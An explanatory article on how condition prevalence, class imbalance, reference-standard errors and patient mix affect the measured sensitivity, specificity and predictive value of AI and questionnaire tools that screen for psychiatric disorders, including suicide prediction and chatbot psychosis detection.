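# How prevalence and class imbalance affect the measured accuracy of AI screening for common and rare psychiatric conditions

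## What does a psychiatric screening tool do, and how are its errors counted?

Psychiatric screening means giving a short, cheap test to many people to find the few who may have a mental disorder and need a proper assessment. Traditionally the test was a questionnaire. Researchers now also build artificial intelligence (AI) tools that take in an interview transcript, a medical record or a voice recording and output a judgement about whether the person has, for example, depression. They often summarise a tool's performance in a single accuracy figure, which depends both on how well the software recognises the condition and on how many of the people tested had it.

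The second part matters a great deal in psychiatry because disorders differ so much in prevalence, the share of a group who have a condition at a given time. *Mental and Substance Use Disorders Prevalence Study* (Ringeisen, Edlund and colleagues, 2023), a US survey in which clinicians interviewed 5,679 adults, estimated that 15.5% of people aged 18 to 65 (about 155 in 1,000) had major depressive disorder in the past year and 0.1% (about 1 in 1,000) had anorexia nervosa.

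### Screening and diagnosis

A positive screen means only that the person needs a closer look. In *Eating disorders*, a chapter of England's national mental health survey, Ridout, Young and colleagues report results from the SCOFF, a questionnaire of five yes-or-no items such as whether food dominated the person's life. Two yeses count as a positive screen, and 9.1% of adults screened positive. After clinically trained interviewers examined some of these people, the researchers estimated that 1.3% of adults both screened positive and had an eating disorder, or about one in seven of those who screened positive.

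The SCOFF also missed people. The interviewers found 26 cases among those who had screened positive, and another 13 among people who had scored too low on the SCOFF but were examined because of possible autism or psychosis. Those 13 are a third of the cases found, but the SCOFF's true miss rate is unknown, as Ridout and colleagues acknowledge, because the 13 came from an unusual group and nobody examined a random sample of low scorers.

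No blood test or scan confirms depression or schizophrenia. To diagnose them, a clinician compares what the patient says and does with written criteria from one of two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 or the World Health Organization's ICD-11. For major depression, the DSM-5 requires at least five of nine listed symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause distress or impairment, and the clinician has to rule out other explanations, such as a drug, a physical illness or a history of mania. A questionnaire can count symptoms but does badly at the rest. *Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* states that depression questionnaires in general do not collect the history needed to tell one disorder from another, or look into medical conditions that produce similar symptoms.

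Researchers measure a screening tool's accuracy by comparing its output with a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct. A common choice is the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), which Ringeisen and colleagues used. Their interviewers had at least a master's degree in a clinical field, asked set questions, followed up where an answer was unclear and judged whether each symptom was present. Household interviews took 77 minutes on average. Other studies use fully structured interviews, in which the interviewer reads each question word for word and adds nothing. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, describe these as potentially more consistent but possibly less valid. Weaker reference standards are also common, such as a billing code or a social media user's own statement that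 they have depression. Even the best reference standard contains errors, since psychiatrists agree on some diagnoses much less often than on others.

### The main AI tools

Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text, are the newest kind of tool. A researcher gives the model a transcript or clinical note and asks for a judgement, often without first training it on labelled psychiatric cases. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to interviews in which 555 people talked about recent stressful experiences without being asked directly about psychiatric symptoms. For each transcript, the LLM wrote a brief rationale and then answered yes or no, and the researchers compared the answer with a SCID diagnosis. They tried five models, including LLaMA 3 and GPT-5 Mini, all of which newer systems have since overtaken.

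Classifiers are an older design. Researchers fit an algorithm to many past cases with known diagnoses to find the patterns that go with each diagnosis. The input may be questionnaire answers, health records or brain scans. Speech and video tools usually work the same way, using pitch, pauses or facial movement, and some tools use a phone's record of movement and sleep. In a review of the field, *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, Morgado (2026) notes that the typical phone-sensing study had about 60 participants and that only 2% of such studies tested the model on outside data. Morgado also says the evidence on AI in psychiatry is concentrated in depression and anxiety, with far less on schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

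### Two ways to set the test

Researchers can set up a screening tool's test in two ways, whatever input the tool takes, and scores from the two are not comparable.

In the yes-or-no format, the tool answers a separate question about each condition, such as whether the person has depression or whether they have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Each condition has its own error count. A person can get several yeses or none, which fits how disorders occur in real patients. Zhu and colleagues used this format. In their sample, 150 people had an anxiety disorder, 81 had depression and 125 had PTSD, which makes 356 positive labels among the 286 people who had any disorder.

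In the one-of-many format, the tool picks one diagnosis from a list. Exam-style case descriptions usually work this way. So do tests that use a hospital's principal diagnosis as the answer key, because each stay has only one. Each wrong answer in this format counts as two errors. If the tool picks "depression" for a patient with bipolar disorder, it has missed a case of bipolar disorder and raised a false alarm for depression. In the yes-or-no format, the same tool might have answered yes for both conditions and so correctly identified the bipolar disorder.

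The one-of-many format also leaves out healthy people unless the list includes "no disorder". Without that option, a tool can score well by telling disorders apart without having to tell ill people from healthy ones, which is the main job in screening.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 100 people take a yes-or-no test for depression, and 20 of them have it according to the reference standard.

| | Has depression | Does not have depression | Total |
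|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the person | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Tool does not flag the person | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Five basic measures come out of this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag: 72 of 80, or 90%.
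- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition: 16 of 24, or 67%. Machine-learning papers call it precision.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who do not have the condition: 72 of 76, or 95%.
- Accuracy is the share of all people whom the tool classifies correctly: 16 plus 72 out of 100, or 88%.

Accuracy counts the 8 false alarms and the 4 missed cases equally, though they are rarely equally bad. A false alarm may lead to an hour with a clinician, while a missed case may go untreated for years. Sensitivity uses only the table's column of cases, and specificity uses only the column of non-cases. PPV and NPV each use a row, which includes both, so they change with the share of cases even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

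Real tables look more lopsided. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* compares a nine-item depression questionnaire with a standardised diagnostic interview in 4,483 German adults. The questionnaire identified 2.7% of them as depressed and the interview 3.9%. In every thousand people, about 15 were positive on both, 12 on the questionnaire alone, 24 on the interview alone and 949 on neither. The two methods agreed about 964 people in a thousand, but nearly all of these were people whom neither method identified as depressed. If the interview is the reference standard, the questionnaire's sensitivity was only 37.9% and its PPV 54.5%.

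The same questionnaire, the PHQ-9, looked far better in a pooled analysis of 42 studies by Negeri and colleagues, cited in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*. It reached 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Those studies flagged anyone who scored 10 or more out of 27, whereas the German researchers applied a stricter rule that mimics the diagnostic criteria. The reference interviews and the people screened also differed. Most AI tools also produce a score that needs a cutoff, and a lower cutoff catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. A sensitivity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cutoff and the reference standard.

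### How common the conditions are

The US figures below, with 95% confidence intervals, come from Ringeisen and colleagues. The English figures for depression, generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder come from *Common mental health conditions* (Liubertiene, Sloman and colleagues), and the other English figures come from *Mental Health in England* (Morris, Hill and colleagues, 2026). Both English sources use the survey that included the SCOFF.

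| Condition | US adults aged 18–65, past year | Nearest figure for adults in England, 2023/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 15.5% (13.6–17.5) | 3.8%, past week |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 10.0% (8.3–12.1) | 7.5%, past week |
| Alcohol use disorder | 6.7% (5.5–8.0) | – |
| PTSD | 4.1% (3.2–5.1) | – |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 2.5% (1.8–3.5) | 2.2%, past week |
| Bipolar I disorder | 1.5% (0.9–2.5) | 1.9%, positive screen for any bipolar disorder |
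| Schizophrenia spectrum disorders | 1.2% (0.9–1.8) | 0.4%, any psychotic disorder |
| Anorexia nervosa | 0.1% (0.1–0.3) | 1.3%, any eating disorder |

The two columns differ most on depression, probably in large part because they cover different time windows, and far more people are depressed at some point in a year than in any given week. The English survey also used a fully structured interview, and a computer algorithm assigned the diagnoses. Generalised anxiety is about twice as common as depression in the English figures but less common than depression in the American ones.

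The US depression figure may well be too high for today. The fieldwork ran from October 2020 to October 2022, during the pandemic, and the combined household response rate across three successive stages was under 4%. Ringeisen and colleagues weighted their data to correct for this, but weighting cannot correct for it fully. A much larger survey by SAMHSA, the US agency for substance abuse and mental health, gives a lower figure. In its latest edition, the *2025 NSDUH Annual National Report* (2026), 7.4% of adults had a major depressive episode in the past year, according to Becker's Behavioral Health in *US illicit drug use rose by 7.8 million people since 2021*. The table's estimates for rare conditions are uncertain for a different reason, which is that each depends on a handful of cases. For anorexia, the top of the confidence interval is three times the bottom.

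Prevalence also depends on where a tool is used, as psychosis shows most clearly. In private households in England, 0.4% of adults had a psychotic disorder in the past year, according to NHS England's *Psychotic disorder*. OHID's *Estimated prevalence of severe mental illness in England* (2026) estimates from family doctors' records that 0.38% of people aged 14 and over have a history of schizophrenia and another 0.36% a history of some other psychosis. Those are shares of everyone on a practice's list, and the shares among people who book appointments may well be higher. On Australian private psychiatric wards, psychotic disorders made up 5% of overnight stays in 2023–24, according to PPHDRAS (2025), a statistical report on those hospitals. In Australia's public emergency departments, schizophrenia and related disorders accounted for 15% of mental health visits, according to AIHW's *Mental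 health services provided in emergency departments*.

The pattern is less clear for mood disorders. About 1.9% of English adults screen positive for bipolar disorder, but OHID's estimate from doctors' records is only 0.42%. Some of that gap must come from false positives, and some from people whom no doctor has diagnosed. On the Australian private wards, mood disorders, including both bipolar disorder and depression, made up 42% of overnight stays. Depression alone affects 3.8% of English adults in a given week and accounts for at least 15% of overnight psychiatric stays in Australia. The 15% figure, from AIHW's *Admitted mental health-related hospitalisations 2020–21*, is a minimum because it covers only stays with "depressive episode" as the principal diagnosis, and recurrent depression has a separate code.

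These comparisons mix countries, time windows and definitions, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. *Mental disorders and criminal legal involvement* avoids that problem by using the same SCID interview for every group. It found at least one of six disorders in 41.8% of US prisoners, compared with 24.4% of adults with no criminal legal involvement in the past year.

### From populations to datasets

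Prevalence describes a group of people. The matching term for a dataset is class imbalance, which means a large difference in the number of examples of each condition, or of cases and non-cases, in a training or test set. A dataset's class balance often reflects prevalence, but researchers can change it by choosing whom to include. After a first round of screening, Ringeisen and colleagues deliberately selected everyone who reported psychotic symptoms for a full interview, along with 80% of those with other symptoms and 20% of those with none. This gave them enough cases of schizophrenia to study, and they then used weights to recover the true population shares.

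AI researchers who enrich a test set in this way often skip the second step. In Zhu and colleagues' sample, 14.6% of people had depression, close to the US survey figure, but 22.5% had PTSD, more than five times the share in the US population. A random sample, however, may include too few people with a rare condition. A sample of 1,000 American adults would include about one person with anorexia nervosa, and sensitivity measured on one person can only be 0% or 100%.

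## Why does a positive result mean less when the condition is rare?

When a tool screens for a rare condition, most of the people it flags usually do not have it, even if the tool is good. False alarms come from people without the condition, who make up nearly everyone screened, so a small error rate among them can easily produce more flags than a high detection rate among the few who have it.

### Counting the people flagged

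Suppose 10,000 people take a test with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10% of them have the condition. The test flags 850 of the 1,000 cases. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 9,000 non-cases, or 900 people. So 850 of the 1,750 flagged people have the condition, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 49%.

The table repeats the count for rarer conditions. The last column gives the specificity at which half of the flagged people would have the condition.

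| Prevalence | Cases | Cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | PPV | Specificity needed for a PPV of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 850 | 900 | 49% | 90.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 85 | 990 | 8% | 99.1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.5 | 999 | 0.8% | 99.9% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, while the number of cases found falls by a factor of ten each time.

The general formula comes from the same count. In a group of N people, the true positives number N × prevalence × sensitivity, and the false positives number N × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). PPV is the true positives divided by all positives, and N cancels out:

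PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a test. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, which may not be true when a tool is used in a new population.

The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate gives the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the tool is to flag someone with the condition than someone without it. Here it is 85% ÷ 10%, or 8.5. The odds of having the condition after a positive result are the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. At 1% prevalence, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 8.5 to 99, a probability of about 8%, as before.

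To reach a PPV of 50%, the tool must raise no more false alarms than the number of cases it finds. At 1% prevalence, it can raise only 85 false alarms among 9,900 healthy people, and at 0.1% only eight or nine among 9,990. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since catching every case at 1% prevalence would raise the PPV only from 8% to 9%. *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?* uses a textbook example in which a test with 97% sensitivity and 90% specificity still has a PPV of only about 1% for a disease that affects 0.1% of people.

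If a screening tool had 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity for every psychiatric disorder, its positive results would be right less often for the rarer ones. At US prevalence rates, a positive result would be right about 61% of the time for major depression (15.5% of adults), 9% for schizophrenia spectrum disorders (1.2%) and under 1% for anorexia nervosa (0.1%).

### Meehl and Rosen's argument

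Psychologists have known about this problem since the 1950s. Rosen (1954) used suicide to show the limits of predicting any infrequent event in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*. Meehl and Rosen (1955) gave the classic statement of the problem in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. This field now calls a "cutting score" a cutoff, and the "antecedent probability", or base rate, is the prevalence among the people tested.

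Meehl and Rosen pointed out that a psychologist who knows how common a condition is can often be right most of the time without any test. If 1% of patients have the condition, saying that nobody has it is correct 99% of the time. They argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. They also wrote that "Base rates are virtually never reported," so nobody could check this for most published tests.

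Being more accurate than flagging nobody is a demanding standard. Compared with flagging nobody, a test gains one correct decision for each case it finds and loses one for each false alarm. It is therefore more accurate only if it finds more cases than it raises false alarms, which means a PPV above 50%. This holds for any condition that fewer than half of the group have. The test in the worked example fails to meet the standard at all three prevalences. At 10%, it classifies 89.5% of people correctly, compared with 90% for flagging nobody. At 1%, it classifies just under 90% correctly, compared with 99%.

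*Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives an example with real data from the F scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. The scale counts answers that few people give, and psychologists use it to spot exaggerated symptoms. At a base rate of 45%, a cutoff of 90 classified 82% of people correctly, compared with 55% for always predicting the more common outcome. At a base rate of 16%, the same cutoff classified 74% correctly, while always predicting the more common outcome gave 84%. Raising the cutoff to 100 brought the scale up to 84%, matching that simple prediction. The best cutoff therefore depends partly on prevalence, and a developer who tunes it on a sample with many cases will probably set it too low for a population with few.

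Clinicians still neglect base rates. *Clinical Reasoning*, a paper on psychological assessment, suggests this is partly because many psychologists work in places where almost every client has a problem, so they easily forget what is typical in the wider population.

Like plain accuracy, Meehl and Rosen's standard counts every error equally, so flagging nobody can score best even though it finds no one who needs help.

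### Screening for many conditions at once

A tool that answers a separate yes-or-no question about each condition also flags more healthy people, because each question can produce a false alarm. Suppose a tool makes 20 checks, each with 95% specificity, and the errors are independent. A healthy person has a 95% chance of passing one check, a 90% chance of passing two (0.95 × 0.95), and a 36% chance of passing all 20 (0.95²⁰). The tool therefore flags 64% of healthy people for at least one condition. To bring that down to 5%, each check would need a specificity of about 99.7%.

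The US non-profit Mental Health America already offers broad screens of this kind on its website. According to its page *Take a Mental Health Test*, a universal screen covers over 12 conditions in 5 to 10 minutes, and another covers 30 conditions in 10 to 15 minutes. If every check had 95% specificity and the errors were independent, 12 checks would flag 46% of healthy people at least once, and 30 checks would flag 79%. These percentages are illustrations, not estimates for either questionnaire, whose checks may be more or less specific.

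The errors are also unlikely to be independent. *Application of Bayes' Theorem in Valuating Depression Tests Performance* notes that the results of several psychological tests are generally correlated, even among people with the same true diagnosis. Someone who sleeps badly and worries a lot may screen positive for depression, generalised anxiety and PTSD because the symptoms overlap.

When errors are correlated in this way, fewer people get false alarms, but the total number of false alarms stays the same on average. Twenty checks with a 5% false alarm rate produce an average of one false alarm per healthy person. If the errors coincided completely, the average would still be one, but 5% of healthy people would get 20 false alarms each and the rest would get none.

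Real tools presumably fall in between. Suppose a fifth of healthy people are under strain and have a 20% chance of a false alarm on each check, while everyone else has a 1.25% chance. The average is still 5% per check, but the share of healthy people with at least one false alarm falls from 64% to 38%. Those 38% average between two and three false alarms each. A clinician might treat three positive results as independent evidence when all three came from the same period of strain.

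### Predicting suicide and self-harm

Suicide prediction is the best-studied case of AI applied to a rare psychiatric outcome. Because it concerns a future event, the calculation uses the share of people who will have the event within the follow-up period instead of prevalence, but is otherwise the same.

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records and about 249,000 suicides and episodes of self-harm. In studies that followed a whole group of patients over time, the algorithms had 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity for suicide. The average one-year suicide rate in those studies was 0.7%, which gave a PPV of 6%. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, sensitivity (46%) and specificity (95%) were almost the same, but the rate was 2.1% and the PPV was 17%.

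Many of the more impressive results come from case-control studies, in which researchers set the prevalence themselves by choosing how many cases and non-cases to include. Two studies in the review show how much prevalence affects PPV. In 2023, Edgcomb and colleagues tested an algorithm on records of 600 children treated in emergency departments, 47% of them cases. Its likelihood ratio was 10.4 and its PPV was 90%. In 2018, Simon and colleagues tested theirs on about 3.6 million records from mental health outpatients, very few of whom died by suicide in the next 90 days. Its likelihood ratio was slightly better, at 11.0, but its PPV was 0.3%.

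Spittal and colleagues also calculated what an algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10, about the best of their pooled results, would achieve in different groups:

| Outcome within a year | Share of people affected | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide, after leaving a psychiatric ward | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
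| Self-harm, after leaving a psychiatric ward | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Even the bottom rows overstate the PPV a hospital could expect, because hospitals mostly need predictions for the coming days or weeks. About 2.1% of people who leave a psychiatric ward harm themselves within four weeks, compared with 6.5% within a year, so the PPV is lower over the shorter period. Only three of the 53 studies were at low risk of bias. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

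Chen, Schultebraucks and Wu (2026) are more hopeful. In *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry*, they say AI shows real promise in suicide prediction and cite a model tested on 1,818 patients after an emergency department visit. Its AUROC, the probability that a tool scores a random case above a random non-case, was about 0.77 for suicide attempts within a month and 0.79 within six months, better than clinicians achieved alone. But AUROC does not take prevalence into account, and Chen and colleagues cite no PPV for the model. The cohort studies of self-harm that Spittal and colleagues pooled had a similar AUROC, 0.80, with a PPV of 17%. So the model may well be better than clinicians' judgement and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

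### Detecting psychosis among chatbot users

Chatbot companies look for rare mental states in a much larger population. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people (The Decoder, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*).

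A detector with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity would find 476,000 of those 560,000 people and wrongly flag about 80 million others. With 99.9% specificity, it would still wrongly flag about 800,000, for a PPV of 37%. Checking every message increases the risk of false alarms. If the detector had 99.9% specificity on each message and its errors were independent, a healthy person who sent 100 messages would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

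False positives also raise the estimate of how common the condition is. A detector with 99.9% specificity would flag 0.1% of users even if none of them had psychosis or mania, which is more than the 0.07% that OpenAI reported. If the specificity were 99.95% and the sensitivity 85%, a measured rate of 0.07% would mean a true rate of about 0.02%, and most of the flags would be false. Low sensitivity lowers the estimate, since a detector that misses half the cases and raises no false alarms would measure a true rate of 0.14% as 0.07%. OpenAI's post gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its detector, so the direction of any error is unknown.

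OpenAI cautions that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and that its estimates may change materially. In a footnote, it adds that finding a useful share of the unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives, and compares this with testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Because these conversations are rare, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult, and warns that error rates on these do not represent ordinary use.

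### When a low PPV is acceptable

Screening for rare conditions can still be useful. In the worked example, a positive result raises a person's chance of having the condition from 1% to 8%, which may be enough to justify further assessment.

A negative result is informative too. At 1% prevalence, the tool leaves 8,925 people unflagged, and 15 of them have the condition, so a negative result lowers a person's risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600. The NPV is 99.8%, but a test that flagged people at random would have an NPV of 99%. The fall in risk is a better guide to how much a negative result tells us, and it depends heavily on sensitivity. In the suicide studies, the NPV was 99%, yet the algorithms had classed more than half of the people who died as low risk.

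#### Adding a second test

The usual way to deal with false alarms is to give everyone who screens positive a better test. Suppose the 1,075 people flagged at 1% prevalence take a second test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and its errors are independent of the first test's. It confirms 68 of the 85 cases and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 non-cases. The PPV rises from 8% to 58%, and only 1,075 of the 10,000 people have to take the longer test. However, the two tests together find 68 of the original 100 cases, while the first alone found 85.

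The gain from a second test shrinks if both tests make the same mistakes. Vrieze warns that independent and valid evidence is rare, and that the correlation between two tests may differ between cases and non-cases. If the second test had a 20% chance of wrongly flagging each person the first test wrongly flagged, it would wrongly flag 198 of them, and the PPV would be only 26%. For this reason, asking a language model the same question twice about the same transcript would probably add little, while an interview that collects new information should do better.

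Two-stage screening also needs a second test that is clearly better than the first. A clinician can interview someone to find out whether they have depression or an eating disorder, but no interview can establish whether they will attempt suicide next month. Many of the suicide algorithms are meant to trigger a further risk assessment, but Spittal and colleagues found them no more accurate than traditional risk scales. Those scales were poor enough that several countries' guidelines advise against using them to allocate care.

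#### Weighing the two kinds of error

The lowest acceptable PPV depends on what happens to the people flagged. At 1% prevalence, the tool raises 990 false alarms to find 85 cases, or about 12 for each case. Following up every flag is worthwhile if missing a case does more than about 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. At 0.1% prevalence, missing a case would have to do more than about 118 times as much harm. Evaluators can account for this trade-off with a score called net benefit.

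Vrieze considers whether to hospitalise a patient who has a suicide plan but denies any intention to act on it, assuming a 1% risk of suicide. If a missed suicide counts as 225 units of harm and a needless admission as 100, the expected harm is 2.25 from sending the patient home and 99 from admitting them, so sending them home is better. If the values are 1,000 and 1, the expected harms are 10 and 0.99, so admission is better. The numbers are invented, and Vrieze asks whose values should count and how anyone could measure them. But the example shows that a 1% risk can justify a simple, harmless response without justifying a drastic one.

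Some evidence supports using suicide algorithms in this way. Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation of an algorithm with 95% specificity. Active contact and follow-up was cost-effective if the algorithm's sensitivity was at least 17%, and cognitive behavioural therapy was cost-effective if it was at least 36%. The pooled sensitivity of 45% is above both thresholds. Spittal and colleagues are still not persuaded, because more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves would score below the cutoff and miss out on help that might have worked. They would rather give every patient treated in hospital for self-harm a proper assessment and aftercare.

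Clinicians could realistically interview every self-harm patient, because these patients are already in hospital and about 16% of them harm themselves again within a year. For anorexia in the general population, they would have to interview about 1,000 adults to find one case, which is not realistic. A cheap screen may then be the only affordable way to look for cases, even if most people it flags do not have anorexia.

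## Do sensitivity and specificity hold when a tool moves to another population?

The calculations above used the same sensitivity and specificity for a tool at every prevalence. Textbooks generally allow this. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes the two measures as "inherently stable", though it adds that features of a study or its population can make them vary with prevalence. Specificity is calculated only from non-cases, so recruiting twice as many non-cases of the same kind roughly doubles the false alarms and leaves specificity the same. Likewise, changing the number of cases doesn't affect sensitivity if they are of the same kind.

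Populations rarely differ only in prevalence. A psychiatric clinic has a larger share of depressed people than the town around it, but its depressed patients are also likely to be more severely ill, and most of its other patients have some other disorder. A change in sensitivity or specificity caused by a different mix of patients is called a spectrum effect.

### How the mix of patients changes both figures

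The idea goes back to Ransohoff and Feinstein's *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978). They warned that a test can seem better than it is at both ruling a disease in and ruling it out if researchers try it on too narrow a range of ill and healthy people. Their examples were a blood test for cancer and another for bacterial infection, which both seemed promising at first but later disappointed.

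Suppose a depression tool flags 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. It correctly clears 97% of healthy people, but only 60% of people with another psychiatric disorder, whose poor sleep and low mood look like depression. The same tool then performs very differently in two places:

| | Community | Psychiatric clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that are severe | 20% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 88% |
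| Share of non-cases with another disorder | 5% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 64% |

Applying the clinic's figures to a community where 4% of people were depressed would give a predicted PPV of about 9%, but the real PPV would be more than a third.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that the effect occurs because most diseases range continuously from clearly absent to clearly present, and most test errors involve people near the dividing line. Someone with five symptoms of depression can meet the DSM-5 criteria and someone with four cannot, but the two are hard to tell apart with a questionnaire. In their simulations, sensitivity fell and specificity rose as the average person became healthier, and each varied by about 30 percentage points.

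In the simulations, a test was also more accurate when few people were near the line between healthy and ill. At 20% prevalence, it had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity in a population that varied smoothly from healthy to ill, and 98% and 99% when the healthy and the ill formed two well-separated groups. Researchers can create the second pattern unintentionally by recruiting patients from a hospital and healthy people from the community.

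Real tests vary in much the same way. According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, Leeflang and colleagues (2013) re-analysed 23 meta-analyses of medical tests and found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point rise in prevalence.

Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, later examined 6,909 studies. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence with the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds of detecting a case were 1.47 times as high, and the odds of correctly ruling out a non-case were 0.47 times as high. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at low prevalence, that would mean about 85% and 81% at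 high prevalence. Fewer than a tenth of the studies concerned neurology or psychiatry, so the shift may differ in size for mental disorders. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence is partly a stand-in for how ill the patients are. Only 14 of the 92 reviews they drew on discussed the spectrum effect.

### Errors in the reference standard

Studies also differ in how they diagnose the condition, and a few wrong diagnoses matter far more when the condition is rare. Suppose an interview identifies every true case but also wrongly diagnoses 2% of non-cases. A tool with a true sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 90% is evaluated against that interview, and the tool and the interview make their errors independently.

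In a sample of 1,000 people with 500 true cases, the interview wrongly identifies 10 others as cases, and the tool's measured sensitivity is 84%. In a sample of 1,000 with only 10 true cases, the interview wrongly identifies about 20 others as cases. The tool flags about two of those 20 and correctly does not flag the rest, so its measured sensitivity drops to 35%.

The result also depends on who gets the interview. To save money, researchers often interview everyone the tool flags but only some of the others. If the tool flags 85 of 100 cases and the researchers interview a tenth of the rest, they will find only one or two of the 15 missed cases. Unless they weight those cases to account for the people they skipped, measured sensitivity will be about 98% instead of 85%.

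### Study designs that flatter a tool

Many AI studies in psychiatry are case-control studies, which recruit cases and non-cases separately. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching chapter, warns that such studies tend to select people whose true status is more clear-cut than it would be in a clinic. They therefore tend to leave out borderline patients, the ones clinicians would most like help with.

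Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. In a case-control study with patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In the general population, it has 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. A family doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection would expect a PPV of 78% based on the case-control study, but the actual PPV would be 50%.

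*Machine learning for the diagnosis accuracy of bipolar disorder* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 case-control studies. About 37% of the people in the studies had bipolar disorder, compared with 1% to 1.5% of the population. The models had 88% sensitivity and 89% specificity when the non-cases were healthy, but 84% sensitivity and 82% specificity when the non-cases had depression.

The gap is in the expected direction, but it could be due to chance because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the two comparisons come from different sets of studies. The comparison with depression is more useful because clinicians first diagnose nearly 60% of people with bipolar disorder as depressed, but it still leaves out everyone with anxiety, psychosis or a personality disorder.

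Researchers sometimes build test sets with equal numbers of people with each condition. This changes a tool's specificity, which is an average over all the non-cases, but not its sensitivity, provided they sample the cases of each condition at random. For example, a depression tool may often mistake bipolar disorder for depression but rarely mistake anorexia for it. If the test set has as many anorexia patients as bipolar patients, the tool's specificity for depression will be higher than in a clinic that sees far more bipolar disorder than anorexia.

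Many researchers test LLMs on textbook vignettes. These are written to illustrate a diagnosis, so the key symptoms are usually present and clearly described. Real patients forget dates, play down their drinking and have symptoms that only partly meet the criteria. A high score on vignettes shows that a model has learned the diagnostic criteria, but not that it can apply them to an ordinary interview.

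### The PHQ-9 in different settings

The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire is the best psychiatric example because many researchers have tested it. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) uses the individual records of 44,503 people from 100 studies. The results below use the standard cutoff of 10 points.

| Reference standard | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
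|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured interview, designed for clinicians | 47 | 85% | 85% |
| MINI, a brief structured interview | 33 | 74% | 89% |
| Other fully structured interviews | 20 | 64% | 88% |

Sensitivity varies by 21 percentage points although the questions and the cutoff are the same. Negeri and colleagues attribute this to the fully structured interviews, which earlier research had found to produce many false diagnoses. When an interview gives a false diagnosis, the questionnaire appears to miss someone who was probably not depressed. Each row also comes from studies of different people, so the interview may not explain the whole gap.

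The choice of non-cases mattered less. Some studies included people who already had a diagnosis or were in treatment, and who would not need screening. When Negeri and colleagues analyzed only people confirmed to be neither diagnosed nor in treatment, specificity against the semi-structured interviews rose from 85% to 89% and sensitivity stayed the same.

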